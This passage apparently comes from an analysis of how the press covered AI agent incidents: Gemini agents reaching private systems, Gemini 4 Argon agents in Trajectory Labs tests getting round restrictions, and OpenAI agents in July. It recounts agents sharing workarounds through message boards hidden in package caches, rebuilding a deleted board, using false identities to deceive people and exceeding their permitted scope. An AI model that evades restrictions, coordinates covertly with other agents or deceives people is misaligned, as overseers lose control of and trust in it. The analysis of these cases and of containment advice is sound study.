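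Scientific American's headline is much less careful than its text. Readers who saw only "went rogue again" would have learned the opposite of what Martin was trying to explain. The article was long and included interviews, so it had room for distinctions that a four-sentence newsflash does not. But lack of space is a poor excuse for the longer November articles, since one sentence about who had opened the internet connection and why would have been enough.

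### Punto Informatico's two articles

Colantuoni wrote about Gemini for Punto Informatico in both September and November. His articles are therefore the best available test of whether earlier coverage changed a writer's language, and they show little sign that it did.

Punto Informatico's *Google Gemini ha attaccato tre aziende a maggio* ("Google Gemini attacked three companies in May") describes a single event in its headline and gives the number of targets and the month. Its summary adds that the agents caused no damage. The November headline, "Gemini 4 Argon agents can get round the restrictions", mentions no event, target or date. Of these two headlines, Colantuoni used the broader one for the November case, even though Gemini got into private systems in the May case and, as far as anyone knows, did not in the November one.

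His subheadings sharpen the contrast. In September the agents "hanno capito l'errore e terminato l'azione" ("understood the error and ended the action"), and in November they "ignore the instructions". A regular reader of the site could easily conclude that Gemini had become less obedient over the summer. Neither article points the reader to the other explanation, that the two testers had given very different instructions.

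Colantuoni used the word "fughe" ("escapes") in September, but in quotation marks and only after explaining that a faulty configuration had let the agents onto the internet. He seems to have toned the word down deliberately, since his source was the Wall Street Journal article with "breakout" in its web address. In November he did not use the word at all, despite two months of headlines about escapes.

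He was less consistent about misalignment. In September he reported Google's view that the May incident was not an alignment problem, which he defined in brackets as carrying out tasks other than those assigned. In November he concluded that protections against misalignment do not work. The November agents were not obviously misaligned by his September definition, since they were still pursuing the task Trajectory Labs had assigned. That definition was too narrow, because it leaves out a model that pursues the right task by unacceptable means. Google had given him a reassuring interpretation in September, and nobody seems to have done so in November, which may explain why he judged the second case more harshly.

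### The comparison with OpenAI's agents

Sulikowski is the only November writer known to have mentioned an earlier incident. He begins the body of his Geekweek Interia article by recalling the scandals over agents built on OpenAI's technology using unauthorised and ethically doubtful methods. He then presents Gemini 4 Argon as proof that newer software behaves no better. He does not describe the scandals, so readers have to rely on memory, and they are most likely to remember the successful attack on Hugging Face.

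The message board best justifies the comparison, and the resemblance is closer than he suggests. The OpenAI agents could install software packages from a store called Artifactory, and they left messages for one another by creating folders in its cache. 凤凰网 reports that the Trajectory Labs agents also built their board in a cache of software packages. Both groups used their boards to share ways around restrictions. Many of the OpenAI agents in July also had impossible tasks, although those tasks were impossible by accident.

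Two groups of agents running on different companies' models therefore did much the same thing in similar circumstances, which is decent evidence that the behaviour is not peculiar to OpenAI. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research had drawn a similar conclusion in August from other companies' incidents. Scientific American paraphrased him as saying that the problem might be "stubborn rather than a quirk" of one company's training.

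The coincidence is less strange than it first appears, because agents in separate environments often have few places in common, and a package store may be the only one they can all write to. Wijk and colleagues explain that Artifactory does not separate its users' activity, so the July agents could see traces of one another before any of them tried to communicate. OpenAI had also described the board publicly in August, so agents with internet access in October could in principle have read about it, though nothing suggests that they did.

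The two incidents also differed greatly in scale. The July agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent acted as coordinator and handed out hundreds of assignments, and some risked failing their own tasks by taking part in experiments to gather information for the rest. When OpenAI deleted an earlier board, the agents made another. IT Home gives one detailed example from the Trajectory Labs tests, in which one agent shared a method and another used it. At most 80 agents took part, and no known account describes a leader, a division of labour or a joint attack.

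The board justifies comparing how the agents cooperated, but not treating the November incident as a repeat of the Hugging Face incident. Sulikowski could have made the narrower comparison in a sentence, but he mentions the board in his opening and OpenAI's agents further down without connecting them.

AISI's case would have been a better comparison. Its agents had internet access by design, used false identities to deceive real people, and failed in their most serious attempts. One left public messages offering to work with other agents, and later agents used the accounts it had left behind. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task without exceeding the permitted scope. The main difference counts against Gemini, because AISI had switched off the misuse filters while Trajectory Labs had left the provider's safeguards on.

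AISI also warned evaluators in its report that "good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries", and recommended monitoring that could block an agent's actions in real time. This advice had been public for well over two months when Trajectory Labs connected its agents to the internet for the October tests and relied on the model's own safeguards. A journalist who remembered the August case could have asked the company why it had not followed the advice.
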